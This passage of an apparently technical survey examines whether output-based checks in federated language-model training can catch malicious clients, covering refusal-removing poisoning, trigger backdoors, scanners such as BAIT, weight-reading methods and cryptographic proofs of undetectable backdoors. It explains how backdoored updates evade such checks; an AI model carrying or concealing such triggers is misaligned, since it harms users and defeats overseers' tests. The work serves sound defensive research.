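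The scoring seems to work for these purposes. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a participant who trained on twice as much text as another got a clearly higher rating, and one whose model was three rounds behind soon fell in the ranking. The live run produced a model about as good as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps, though nobody knows exactly how much text the participants used.

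The scoring also removes saboteurs whose updates raise the loss. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that it may still miss some malicious behaviour, and that a single very large update may enter the average before the sender's rating drops. Rescaling the updates limits the second risk. Damage to safety is an example of the first, because the random web text used for scoring contains few dangerous requests followed by refusals.

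Adding refusals to the test text would give only limited protection, because the server scores the average loss. The final stage of the Covenant-72B run included instruction data, about 27 percent of that stage's mixture, according to Lidin and colleagues. Suppose refusals make up 1 percent of a server's test text, and an update raises the loss on them by 0.5 while lowering the loss on everything else by 0.01. The average loss then falls by 0.0049, so the update gets a positive score even though refusals have become much less likely. To detect this, the server would have to score refusals separately, which would add a simple safety test to the task test.

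### Skill and safety in the same experiment

A task score depends only on how a model responds to the task questions. Two models can answer every task question identically and still respond differently to a request for help with a weapon. A threshold on the task score therefore cannot limit the rate of harmful responses unless the two are linked, for example because harmful training tends to damage ordinary skills. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a link exists.

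The preliminary study in *Safe-FedLLM* measured both safety and skill. It largely kept Ye and colleagues' set-up and safety scores but used the newer models Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To measure skill, it used the opening questions of MT-Bench, a set of ordinary requests in areas such as writing, reasoning and coding. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, graded the answers, and MT-Bench grades run up to 10. The table compares Llama3.1-8B's results with no malicious clients and with two malicious clients out of ten. MaliciousGen is the machine-written set of harmful examples.

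| Honest data | Malicious data | String matching (% safe) | MD-Judge (% safe) | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 90.77 → 60.77 | 75.77 → 20.77 | 2.72 → 3.18 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 90.58 → 60.19 | 75.77 → 15.96 | 2.90 → 2.88 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 84.81 → 52.50 | 53.85 → 10.58 | 4.17 → 3.78 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 82.31 → 51.15 | 52.69 → 6.54 | 4.16 → 3.93 |

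Safety collapsed in all four cases, while the skill score rose in one, stayed level in one and fell somewhat in two. The paper gives no error bars, but the attack-free runs give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. The two attack-free LMSYS-Chat runs contain no malicious data, so they should be repeats of each other, and they scored 2.72 and 2.90. The rise to 3.18 is larger than that gap, but there are too few runs to conclude that malicious clients improve a model. The results do suggest that a large loss of safety can occur without a visible loss of skill.

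Any absolute threshold low enough to accept both attack-free LMSYS-Chat models would also have accepted all 16 attacked versions of Llama3.1-8B. The lower of those two models scored 2.72, and every attacked version scored higher, including those with malicious shares of 30, 40 and 50 percent.

### Why answering everything can help a score

MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so a refusal never earns a good grade. Suppose a model refuses 5 percent of ordinary requests by mistake, and the grader gives 1 for a refusal and an average of 7 for an answer. The model's score is 6.7. If harmful training stops it from refusing anything and lowers the average grade for its answers to 6.8, its score rises to 6.8. The model has become slightly worse at answering and much less safe, but a check based on this score would count the update as an improvement.

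Safety training may have a drawback beyond mistaken refusals. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) describes a "safety tax", identified by Huang and colleagues, in which too much safety training makes a model worse at reasoning and other tasks. If so, undoing some of that training might restore some of the lost skill. The loss doesn't seem inevitable, since the same paper describes newer methods that make models safer without harming their reasoning.

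Harmful examples can even teach a model the useful skill of answering questions. Each example is a request followed by a detailed answer, and a model that has only learned to continue web text can learn from this pattern. Llama3.1-8B's very low scores suggest that it still had much of this skill to learn. This may explain why the malicious clients raised its score with LMSYS-Chat, where honest training had left it at 2.72, and lowered it with WildChat, where honest training had brought it above 4 and it had further to fall. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

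### Does harmful training usually damage skills?

In most of the cases tested in *Safe-FedLLM*, harmful training did not lower the model's MT-Bench score. Across both models, all four combinations of data and all four malicious shares, the study has 32 attacked models to compare with attack-free ones. Of these, 18 scored higher than the attack-free model in the same series, and 14 scored lower.

The reply is strongest for Llama3.1-8B and WildChat, where all eight attacked models scored 0.16 to 0.42 points lower than their attack-free counterparts. The drops didn't grow steadily with the number of malicious clients. With BeaverTails, for example, the score was 3.78 with two malicious clients and 4.01 with four, though the model with four was less safe. A relative check might detect drops this small if the server used many more questions, but it would also have to tolerate honest updates that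 lower the score as much. When the paper's defence removed malicious influence from one of these runs, string matching judged 81 percent of answers safe, but the MT-Bench score was 3.02, well below the undefended model's 3.95.

The Qwen2.5-7B results do not support the reply. When half of the clients were malicious, string matching classified between 39 and 50 percent of the answers from the four trained models as safe, down from more than 97 percent. All four models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than their attack-free counterparts. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, for instance, the score rose from 5.14 to 5.17.

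These scores are for combined models, and a malicious client's own model may lose more skill, especially if the client trains it for a long time on a narrow set of examples. The check would then be useful for rejecting some careless attackers, though for a reason that has little to do with safety. An adaptive attacker, however, knows that a loss of skill leads to rejection and so has a reason to avoid it. A link between harm and lost skill that holds only for careless attackers therefore can't support a guarantee against adaptive ones.

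### Honest clients with unusual data

The check can also reject honest clients. Suppose a project trains a chat model for a country where most users write in English and some in Welsh, and one honest client has mostly Welsh text. Its update lowers the loss on Welsh by 0.40 and raises the loss on English by 0.03. If 2 percent of the server's test text is Welsh, the average loss goes up by about 0.021, and the client gets a negative score. If 10 percent is Welsh, the average loss goes down by 0.013, and the same update passes.

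In a federated project the server often can't know which mixture is right, because it never sees the clients' data. Zeno's theory covers clients with different data, but only if the server's test examples represent all of the data together. Gauntlet assumes that every participant trains on a random sample of the same collection. That is reasonable when the organisers assign the text, but not when hospitals or phone users train on their own data. The check is therefore better suited to geo-distributed pretraining than to federated fine-tuning, where there is more safety training to protect.

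Fang and colleagues warn that their checks make the global model slower to learn from new data, because new data can look like an attack. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *FedGuard* that defences based on the server's own trusted data get much worse when clients' data differ strongly. In their method, every client also trains on a small batch from the server, and the server checks how confident the client's model is on that batch. This gives clients with unusual data something in common with the rest. The method worked in tests on images of digits, clothes and traffic signs, even with 90 percent of the clients malicious, but these tasks are much simpler than chat.

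A rule that always discards the lowest scores, such as dropping the bottom three clients every round, also removes honest clients when none are malicious. This may do little harm if all clients draw on the same data, because different clients may be dropped each time. But a client with unusual data may be dropped every round, and the global model then learns nothing from it. Such a rule can defeat the purpose of the project, since one of the main reasons to use federated learning is to learn from data that other clients lack.

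Testing each update at full strength makes false rejections more likely. Suppose that adding a fraction $a$ of an update changes the test loss by $-0.02a + 0.03a^2$. The whole update raises the loss by 0.01 and fails the check. With ten equally weighted clients, only a tenth of the update enters the average, and that tenth alone lowers the loss by 0.0017. A server can avoid this mistake by scaling the update down before it measures task performance, as Gauntlet does. But using the same scaled-down update for the harmful-output check may dilute the harmful behaviour that the check is meant to detect, so the two checks may need different test models.

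The *Safe-FedLLM* scores show that a strict threshold can reject safer models and accept attacked ones. A server used to clients with WildChat data might reject any model that scores below 3.5 on MT-Bench. That threshold would exclude both attack-free LMSYS-Chat versions of Llama3.1-8B, for which MD-Judge found 76 percent of answers safe, but admit all eight attacked WildChat versions, for which it found at most 11 percent safe. Since a stricter threshold may add so little safety and exclude so many honest contributions, a server has good reason to set a lenient one that still stops broken machines and open sabotage.

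## Behaviour that appears only on certain inputs

Both checks measure how the model responds to inputs the server chose. If an update changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger is present, and none of those inputs contains the trigger, the updated model can answer every test question as a safe model would. The server can therefore accept an unsafe model even if it sets sensible thresholds and asks thousands of questions.

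A small change to the formula for the harmful-output check covers this case. Let $q$ be the share of test questions that contain the trigger, $p_0$ the probability of a harmful answer without the trigger, and $p_1$ the probability with it. If the judge has sensitivity $s$ and never flags a safe answer, the chance that one question produces a flag is

$$s\,\big[(1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1\big] .$$

Suppose $p_0$ is zero and both $p_1$ and $s$ are 0.8. If one test question in a million contains the trigger, the server needs about 4.7 million questions for a 95 percent chance of at least one flag. That is 30 times the 156,000 answers that a full check of every client would produce over the whole run in Ye and colleagues' set-up. If no question contains the trigger, $q$ is zero and the chance of a flag is zero, however many questions the server asks.

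Keeping the test questions secret stops a client from teaching its model safe answers to those particular questions, but it doesn't make the questions any more likely to contain the trigger. The server also can't try every possible trigger. Llama2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, which allows 32,000 triggers of one piece, about a billion of two and 33 trillion of three. A trigger can also be a subject or a writing style, with no fixed wording.

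### Planted behaviour in a federated experiment

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted behaviour appears with and without its trigger. Ten clients, up to four of them malicious, fine-tuned a chat model with LoRA. The main text reports 20 rounds of training, but an appendix reports 10. The paper proposes a defence and also reports results under plain FedAvg with no defence. The table shows the share of roughly 100 test answers that had the planted behaviour, first without the trigger and then with it. Each range covers five types of attack.

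| Planted behaviour | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 40–47% → 43–57% | 28–32% → 28–38% |
| Negative sentiment | 0–3% → 44–92% | 1–15% → 18–52% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0–1% → 40–91% | 0–1% → 36–85% |

A harmful-output check would have exposed the attempts to plant harmful answers. LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered at least 40 percent of harmful requests without any trigger, compared with 0 or 1 percent when the paper's defence filtered the updates. These figures are for the combined model, but the malicious clients' own models were presumably no safer.

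The trigger made little difference to the share of harmful answers. The largest gap for LLaMA2 was 12 percentage points, between 45 and 57 percent, which is about 1.7 standard errors with 100 answers in each condition. A third model, Mistral-7B, gave a smaller share of harmful answers with the trigger than without it in all five attacks. According to Chen and colleagues, the malicious clients' training made the model generally more willing to comply, and this carried over to requests without the trigger.

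Negative sentiment and refusals depended far more on the trigger. A server that asked the LLaMA2 models 100 ordinary questions would have received at most three negative answers or one refusal, few enough to be mistaken for chance. With the trigger, the same models gave negative answers to between 44 and 92 percent of questions.

It is less clear that these models would have passed a task-performance check. Chen and colleagues ran neither check, and they report a perplexity of about 256,000 for the undefended model on its main task. A model that gave equal probability to each of LLaMA2's 32,000 word pieces would have a perplexity of 32,000, so either the measurement was wrong or the model performed very badly.

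### Backdoors that leak less

A model trained to give harmful answers may give them only when the input contains a trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that four of the six models answered, each with its strongest backdoor of this kind.

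| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% |

The Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma models would probably fail a harmful-output check, but the other two would probably pass. In the earlier example with 100 questions and five tolerated flags, the server would accept a model with OLMo's 1 percent harmful rate about 94 percent of the time. Hughes and colleagues trained each model in one place, with no honest clients to dilute the change, so a malicious client in a federated run may find it harder to get the same result.

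The backdoors also left ordinary skills mostly intact. On four standard tests, the backdoored models' average accuracy was within about 2.5 percent of the average for models fine-tuned on the same material without the poisoned examples. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and where scores changed by up to 10 percent. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such changes as a warning sign.

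A server could miss this warning sign if it only sets a minimum score. Removing refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, but planting negative sentiment raised it, and the largest changes came from planted sentiment. The server would have to investigate unexpected improvements too. It would also need a baseline score. Hughes and colleagues had a matching clean model for each backdoored one, but a federated server can't train that clean model without the client's data.

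### Failures that contain nothing harmful

Slanted answers and selective refusals can escape a harmful-output check even if the server knows the trigger. If the server adds the trigger to every question and the model refuses them all, a judge that searches for refusal phrases will count every answer as safe. Slanted answers to ordinary questions can escape because the check includes no ordinary questions, and even if it did, a judge of harmful content might find nothing to flag.

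These are still failures of safety alignment as defined here, because an aligned model also has to help with ordinary requests. A model for patients that refused every question about one medicine could do real damage without producing any harmful text. To detect this, the server would have to test the model with ordinary questions on many subjects and compare its refusal rate and tone across them. An average score on ordinary tasks would reveal very little if only a few questions concerned that medicine.

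Hughes and colleagues tested a backdoor of this type that has no special phrase. The model writes negatively about one famous person whenever that person comes up. In the strongest version for each of the six models, between 55 and 100 percent of answers about the person were negative, compared with at most 3 percent of answers to other questions. They consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark because a defender who doesn't already suspect that person won't find it by searching through individual words. But it is less secret than a hidden phrase, since anyone who asks about the person can see the slant. A server could look for it by asking the model about a long list of well-known people and organisations, but would miss any subject that isn't on the list.

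### A direct test of the two checks

Tang and colleagues report that one participant's specially prepared update reached 80 percent attack success with a 7 percent detection rate, although the same checks stopped naive attempts. In the strong claim's notation, $h_A(w_T)$ was about 0.8 for people who know how to trigger the behaviour, which is above any sensible limit $\tau$. The strong claim therefore fails, at least for checks like theirs, under any threat model that includes such a participant.

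A low detection rate might still help over many rounds. If the server has a 7 percent chance of rejecting each harmful update, and rounds are independent, it would reject at least one of a client's updates over 20 rounds about 77 percent of the time. It could then exclude the client and go back to an earlier version of the model. But a client's updates probably resemble one another, so if the checks miss one, they are likely to miss the next. If the checks also wrongly reject 1.5 percent of harmless updates, as in the earlier example, excluding clients after a single rejection would remove 26 percent of honest clients over 20 independent rounds.

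### Searching for an unknown trigger

The server could instead search for the trigger before it accepts an update. It is better placed to do this than someone who downloads an unfamiliar model from the internet, because it has the weights, can compare them with the global model from before the update, and can search specifically for triggers that produce harmful answers.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) present a scanner that needs only the model's files. They found that backdoored models memorise the examples that installed the backdoor especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. It then collects recurring strings and scores each one for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers. It adds the ten most suspicious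 strings to ordinary prompts to test whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed output, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent. At that rate, scanning 300 harmless updates would produce about 60 false alarms. The server could reduce the number of false alarms and save a lot of computation by scanning only the final global model.

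A trigger that removes refusals may be harder to find than the fixed-output triggers in these tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A model that has stopped refusing gives a different answer to each harmful request, so this case is closer to the insecure-code one, where the evidence comes from six models. The last step also requires choosing which change in behaviour to measure. The researchers counted security flaws for insecure code, and the server could test for removed refusals by repeating the harmful-output check with each suspicious string added to the questions.

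Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work too, which makes the search easier because the defender can succeed with an approximate match. In their smallest model, a single word piece from a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. They warn that an adaptive attacker could make the backdoor require a more exact trigger, and that their tests mainly cover fixed phrases.

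Memorised text may be of little help in finding a trigger that is a subject or a manner of speaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner with one sampling setting, so it doesn't show how the full scanner would perform.

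Another approach, *BAIT* by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the planted answer. It tries every word piece in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 harmless prompts. If one word piece makes the model continue with the same text every time, that text is probably a planted answer. The method needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Across 153 models it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

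BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It detected between 43 and 92 percent of the backdoored models in three families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It also assumes that the backdoor has one fixed answer, which again makes it poorly suited to detecting backdoors that remove refusals.

Hughes and colleagues studied a defender who knows which behaviour to look for, much as a federated server does. Their most successful method adds one candidate word piece at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the pool of about 24,000 candidates, so the experiment measures how well a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, which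 is easier than finding one. Testing one model still required about 3.6 million answers.

Hughes and colleagues also tried using gradients to build a trigger step by step. These methods never recovered the planted trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, which is common in models that are easy to break. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, a typical random token was enough to get 53 percent of harmful requests answered. A defender would have good reason to reject that model without knowing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They consider the most dangerous triggers to be those that depend on the model's understanding of its situation, which a few words may not capture.

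### Reading the trigger from the weights

Searching the weights for a backdoor trigger avoids running the model on millions of prompts. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compares a suspect model with its base model and looks for word pieces that the suspect model's early layers have become unusually sensitive to. Khilar uses about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model to judge how much sensitivity is normal. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate out of tens of thousands was part of the trigger.

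A federated server has the base model and could use other clients' updates as the clean examples, but it can't be sure that those updates are clean. The main test covered two models with fewer than 400 million weights each. The method also fails against attackers who know which statistic it uses. For some kinds of network, there are proofs that no efficient examination of the weights can reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

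Other weight-based methods only classify a model as clean or backdoored. According to Khilar, such detectors have separated clean from poisoned LoRA updates perfectly, but one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. The approach's ROC-AUC also fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, the size that Ye and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used in their federated experiments.

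Knowing the bad behaviour in advance hasn't been enough to find triggers based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues examined the internals of models to find circumstances, such as a statement about what year it is, that would bring out a known bad action. They reconstructed the trigger for simple backdoors built for the experiment, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### Detecting the trigger when someone uses it

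A trigger may be easier to notice when it arrives than to find beforehand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a simple classifier used a backdoored model's internal activity to separate inputs that set off the backdoor from other inputs. Its ROC-AUC was above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers knew the trigger and the backdoor only made the models switch language.

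Such a detector has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger, so it can't help the server decide whether to accept an update and has to run alongside the finished model. Even a small false-alarm rate is then a problem. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real trigger it catches. A company that runs the model on its own machines may accept that and give flagged requests a second check that uses more compute. In federated training, however, every client receives the global model, and a client that runs its own copy can leave the detector out.

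## What can be proved about testing a model by its outputs

Experiments alone can't prove that a defense stops every attacker, but mathematicians and cryptographers have proved several results about attacks in general. The simplest can be proved in one line of probability.

### How rarely random tests meet a rare trigger

Suppose that each test question has probability $q$ of containing the trigger. The chance that at least one of $n$ questions contains it is no larger than the sum of the separate chances:

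$$\Pr[\text{some question contains the trigger}] \le nq .$$

If $q$ is one in a billion and the server sends 10,000 questions, the chance is at most one in 100,000. One in a billion is about the chance that two random word pieces match a two-piece trigger. The formula $(1-ps)^n$ depends on how many harmful answers the judge catches, but this bound holds even for a perfect judge, because no judge can flag an answer that the model never produced.

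Asking more questions of the same kind barely helps. With 10 million questions, the chance of including the trigger is still at most 1 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3 billion. A server that reuses one fixed list gains nothing from repetition, because a trigger missing from the list is missing in every round.

A task benchmark has the same limit, with its own value of $q$. If the trigger is as rare among 10,000 exam questions as among 10,000 harmful requests, running both tests only doubles the bound, to one in 50,000. Even a hit would hardly matter, since one changed answer in 10,000 moves the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Likewise, if the harmful-output check allows a few flags to account for the judge's false alarms, the server would need several hits before it rejected anything.

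Asking more questions (a larger $q$) helps, but the choice of questions matters far more. A server that has narrowed the trigger down to 100 phrases can try them all in 100 questions. A server might hope to choose its questions well enough to find any trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, testing a model's outputs cannot in general rule out a hidden backdoor. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company may have built in a backdoor that lets any customer get a loan by changing a few details of the application in a secret way.

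To make this precise, let $h$ be a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into two groups) that comes from honest training. A backdooring procedure produces another classifier, $\tilde h$, together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter any input slightly and make $\tilde h$ change its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester $T$,

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda) .$$

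The tester $T$ outputs 1 when it classifies the model as backdoored, and $\lambda$ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for every constant $c$. In words, the tester does almost no better than guessing.

The definition has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see:

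- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it passes every efficient tester that can submit inputs of its choice and see the answers.
- It is white-box undetectable if it also passes testers that have the complete model, including every weight.

The first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor whatever training procedure is used. A tester who only queries the model learns almost nothing about whether it has a backdoor, even when choosing each question based on all the earlier answers.

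The proof also shows that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if it can read the backdoored model's weights. Someone inspecting the weights might notice something odd, but couldn't use them to find a trigger. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

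It is harder to prove that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who reads the weights. The 2022 paper proves this for two kinds of small network, each with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. No efficient tester can detect these backdoors, even with all the weights and the training data. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive training that changes every layer, as language model training does.

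Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a network, without changing its answers or greatly increasing its size, so that further training by gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Extra training therefore cannot remove every backdoor. But the rewrite adds a layer, which a client cannot do in a federated run where the server fixes the layers and clients can change only the weights.

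*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does or slowing it much. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation, under which no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. Under these assumptions, the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. For language models, the paper also assumes a method for hiding information in ordinary-looking text. It describes its constructions as "purely theoretical".

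This theorem has little relevance to a federated run. It shows that a backdoored model looks like an honest model that has also been obfuscated, but honest clients don't normally obfuscate their models, so a server could reject every obfuscated update without losing much. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves consider white-box undetectable backdoors unlikely for arbitrary training procedures.

### A preprint on the limits of safety tests

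Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how accurately an evaluator can estimate the harm a model will do in use, given only its answers to $n$ test questions. Let $q$ again be the probability that a test question contains the trigger, and let $u$ be the share of inputs in use that contain it. Let $g$ be the difference between the model's harmful rates with and without the trigger. If the evaluator draws questions at random, every method of estimation has an expected error of at least

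$$\frac{ug}{4}\,(1-q)^n$$

on one of two models: a safe one, or an unsafe one that behaves identically when the trigger is absent.

If an attacker puts the trigger in every request ($u = 1$) and the trigger raises a model's harmful rate from 0 to 80 percent, then with $q$ at one in a billion and 10,000 questions, the bound is almost exactly 20 percentage points. A direct argument gives 40 points. The two models nearly always produce the same test answers, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least 40 points for one of them.

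Srivastava also considers an evaluator who picks each question after seeing the previous answers. The set of triggers is random, and each possible input has probability $q$ of belonging to it. The chance that any of $n$ questions hits a trigger is still at most $nq$ for any strategy, because answers to questions without a trigger don't reveal where the triggers are. But the resulting lower bound on the error, $(qg/4)(1-nq)$, is tiny when $q$ is tiny. Such triggers are as rare in use as in testing, so the average harm is small too.

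An attacker wants a trigger that rarely appears in tests but often appears in use. The paper assumes trapdoor one-way functions, which only the holder of a secret can reverse, to prove that such a trigger can also escape an evaluator who adapts the tests. Under this assumption, every input in use can contain a trigger, yet an efficient evaluator without the secret does almost no better than guessing whether the model is safe.

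These theorems assume that the evaluator uses only the model's outputs. Both checks fit that assumption, but the server that runs them also has the weights. Srivastava points out that the cryptographic theorem fails if the evaluator can compute the function that defines the trigger, because the evaluator could then make triggers itself. The model must contain that function to recognise triggers, so a server that found it in the weights could make triggers too.

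The theorems also assume that the unsafe model shows no sign of being unsafe on any other input, but many of the backdoored models in Hughes and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments gave harmful answers without a trigger. The preprint has a formula for models that leak in this way, but it mistakenly gives zero in the case where it should match the original bound for adaptive evaluators, so how much leakage helps an evaluator remains unsettled. These results come from one preprint by a single author, who notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical models have hidden triggers. The bound for random questions, at least, is easy to verify by hand.

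### From the theorems to the two checks

The argument that the two checks can't guarantee safety goes as follows:

1. The verdict on an update depends only on the test model's outputs for inputs that the server chooses. This is true by definition.
2. For some safe model there is an unsafe one with the same outputs on every input that the server is likely to choose. If the server draws questions from a fixed pool, a rare enough trigger will do. If it searches for better questions, the claim relies on the 2022 theorem and so on one-way functions.
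3. The server accepts the safe model with high probability. Otherwise it would reject honest clients.
4. Since identical outputs get identical verdicts, the server accepts the unsafe model with almost the same probability.
5. A client within the threat model can send an update that produces the unsafe model, and the harmful behaviour survives averaging and later rounds.
6. People who know the trigger count as users, so the final model's harmful rate for them, $h_A(w_T)$, exceeds the limit $\tau$ far more often than $\delta$ allows.

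Most of the doubt concerns what a client can send and how much of it survives. In the 2022 theorem, the attacker delivers a whole model and can choose its design, whereas a federated client controls only the weights of a fixed network, and under LoRA only a small correction to them. None of these theorems covers LoRA updates. The claim is more plausible for clients that can change all the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues have built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. A malicious client would still have to combine such a backdoor with a trained chat model's ordinary abilities.

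Experiments fill part of this gap. The update that Tang and colleagues prepared usually got past the checks they ran, which shows without any cryptography that those checks offer no guarantee. The 2022 theorem shows that a defender who has limited computing time and sees only outputs can't catch every possible backdoor, however good the test questions are.

The conclusion doesn't imply that testing is useless, that most accepted updates are unsafe, or that many attackers could build a backdoor of the kind in the theorems. A server might still detect a backdoor by examining the weights, because the white-box proofs apply only to small networks of a special kind or to obfuscated ones.

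### Are these backdoors too artificial to matter?

One objection is that cryptographers design these backdoors by hand, whereas a malicious client will probably just train its copy of the model on bad examples, and trained behaviour may be easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves say that existing defences make it unlikely that poisoned data alone could produce a white-box undetectable backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, likewise think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscation that one of their proofs uses. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the looser sense that people struggle to work out how it functions.

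Kaneko formalises the objection as a theorem. Every backdoor needs a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The theorem assumes that the attacker can influence training only through labels that mark each example as a trigger or not, and that training on some number of these examples teaches the model the rule well enough to recognise new triggers and ignore other inputs. Under these assumptions, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule.

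A defender with the right examples can therefore reconstruct any rule that an attacker can install through labels. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. A secret key doesn't change this, because it affects the weights only through the labels.

The experiments used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and 10,000 example triggers for each rule. Kaneko trained one copy of each model as the attacker would and another to recognise triggers. The table shows how accurately each copy told triggers from other inputs. Guessing would score 50 percent. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages.

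| Rule that defines a trigger | Attacker's copy | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

In the second row, the attacker's models classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly, but they had memorised those examples without learning a rule that worked on new inputs. The other four backdoors worked, and the defender could copy each one almost as well as the attacker could install it.

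The theorem is a good answer to the claim that a backdoor made with poisoned examples could have cryptographic protection. It helps a server running the two checks much less, because the defender in the theorem already has labelled examples of the trigger, while the server has none until somebody uses the trigger. A phrase of three word pieces is easy to identify from a handful of examples that contain it, but without examples there are far too many possible phrases to try. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule, which the theorem covers, from detecting that a model has a backdoor at all, and notes that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply representative examples.

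One of the experiments tested whether a defender could find examples without help. The trigger was one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. An existing search tool proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's own answers served as labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search tool was also given the backdoor's fixed answer, but a backdoor that removes refusals has no fixed answer.

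The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly. A federated server can't tell from a client's weights whether they came from training. A project could limit its threat model to clients who train normally on bad data, but it would have to justify that limit by some means other than the two checks.

### When defence is provably possible

Christiano and colleagues study a defender who waits until someone uses the model and then decides whether the input is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

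1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a share $q$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

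$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(dq)\big) ,$$

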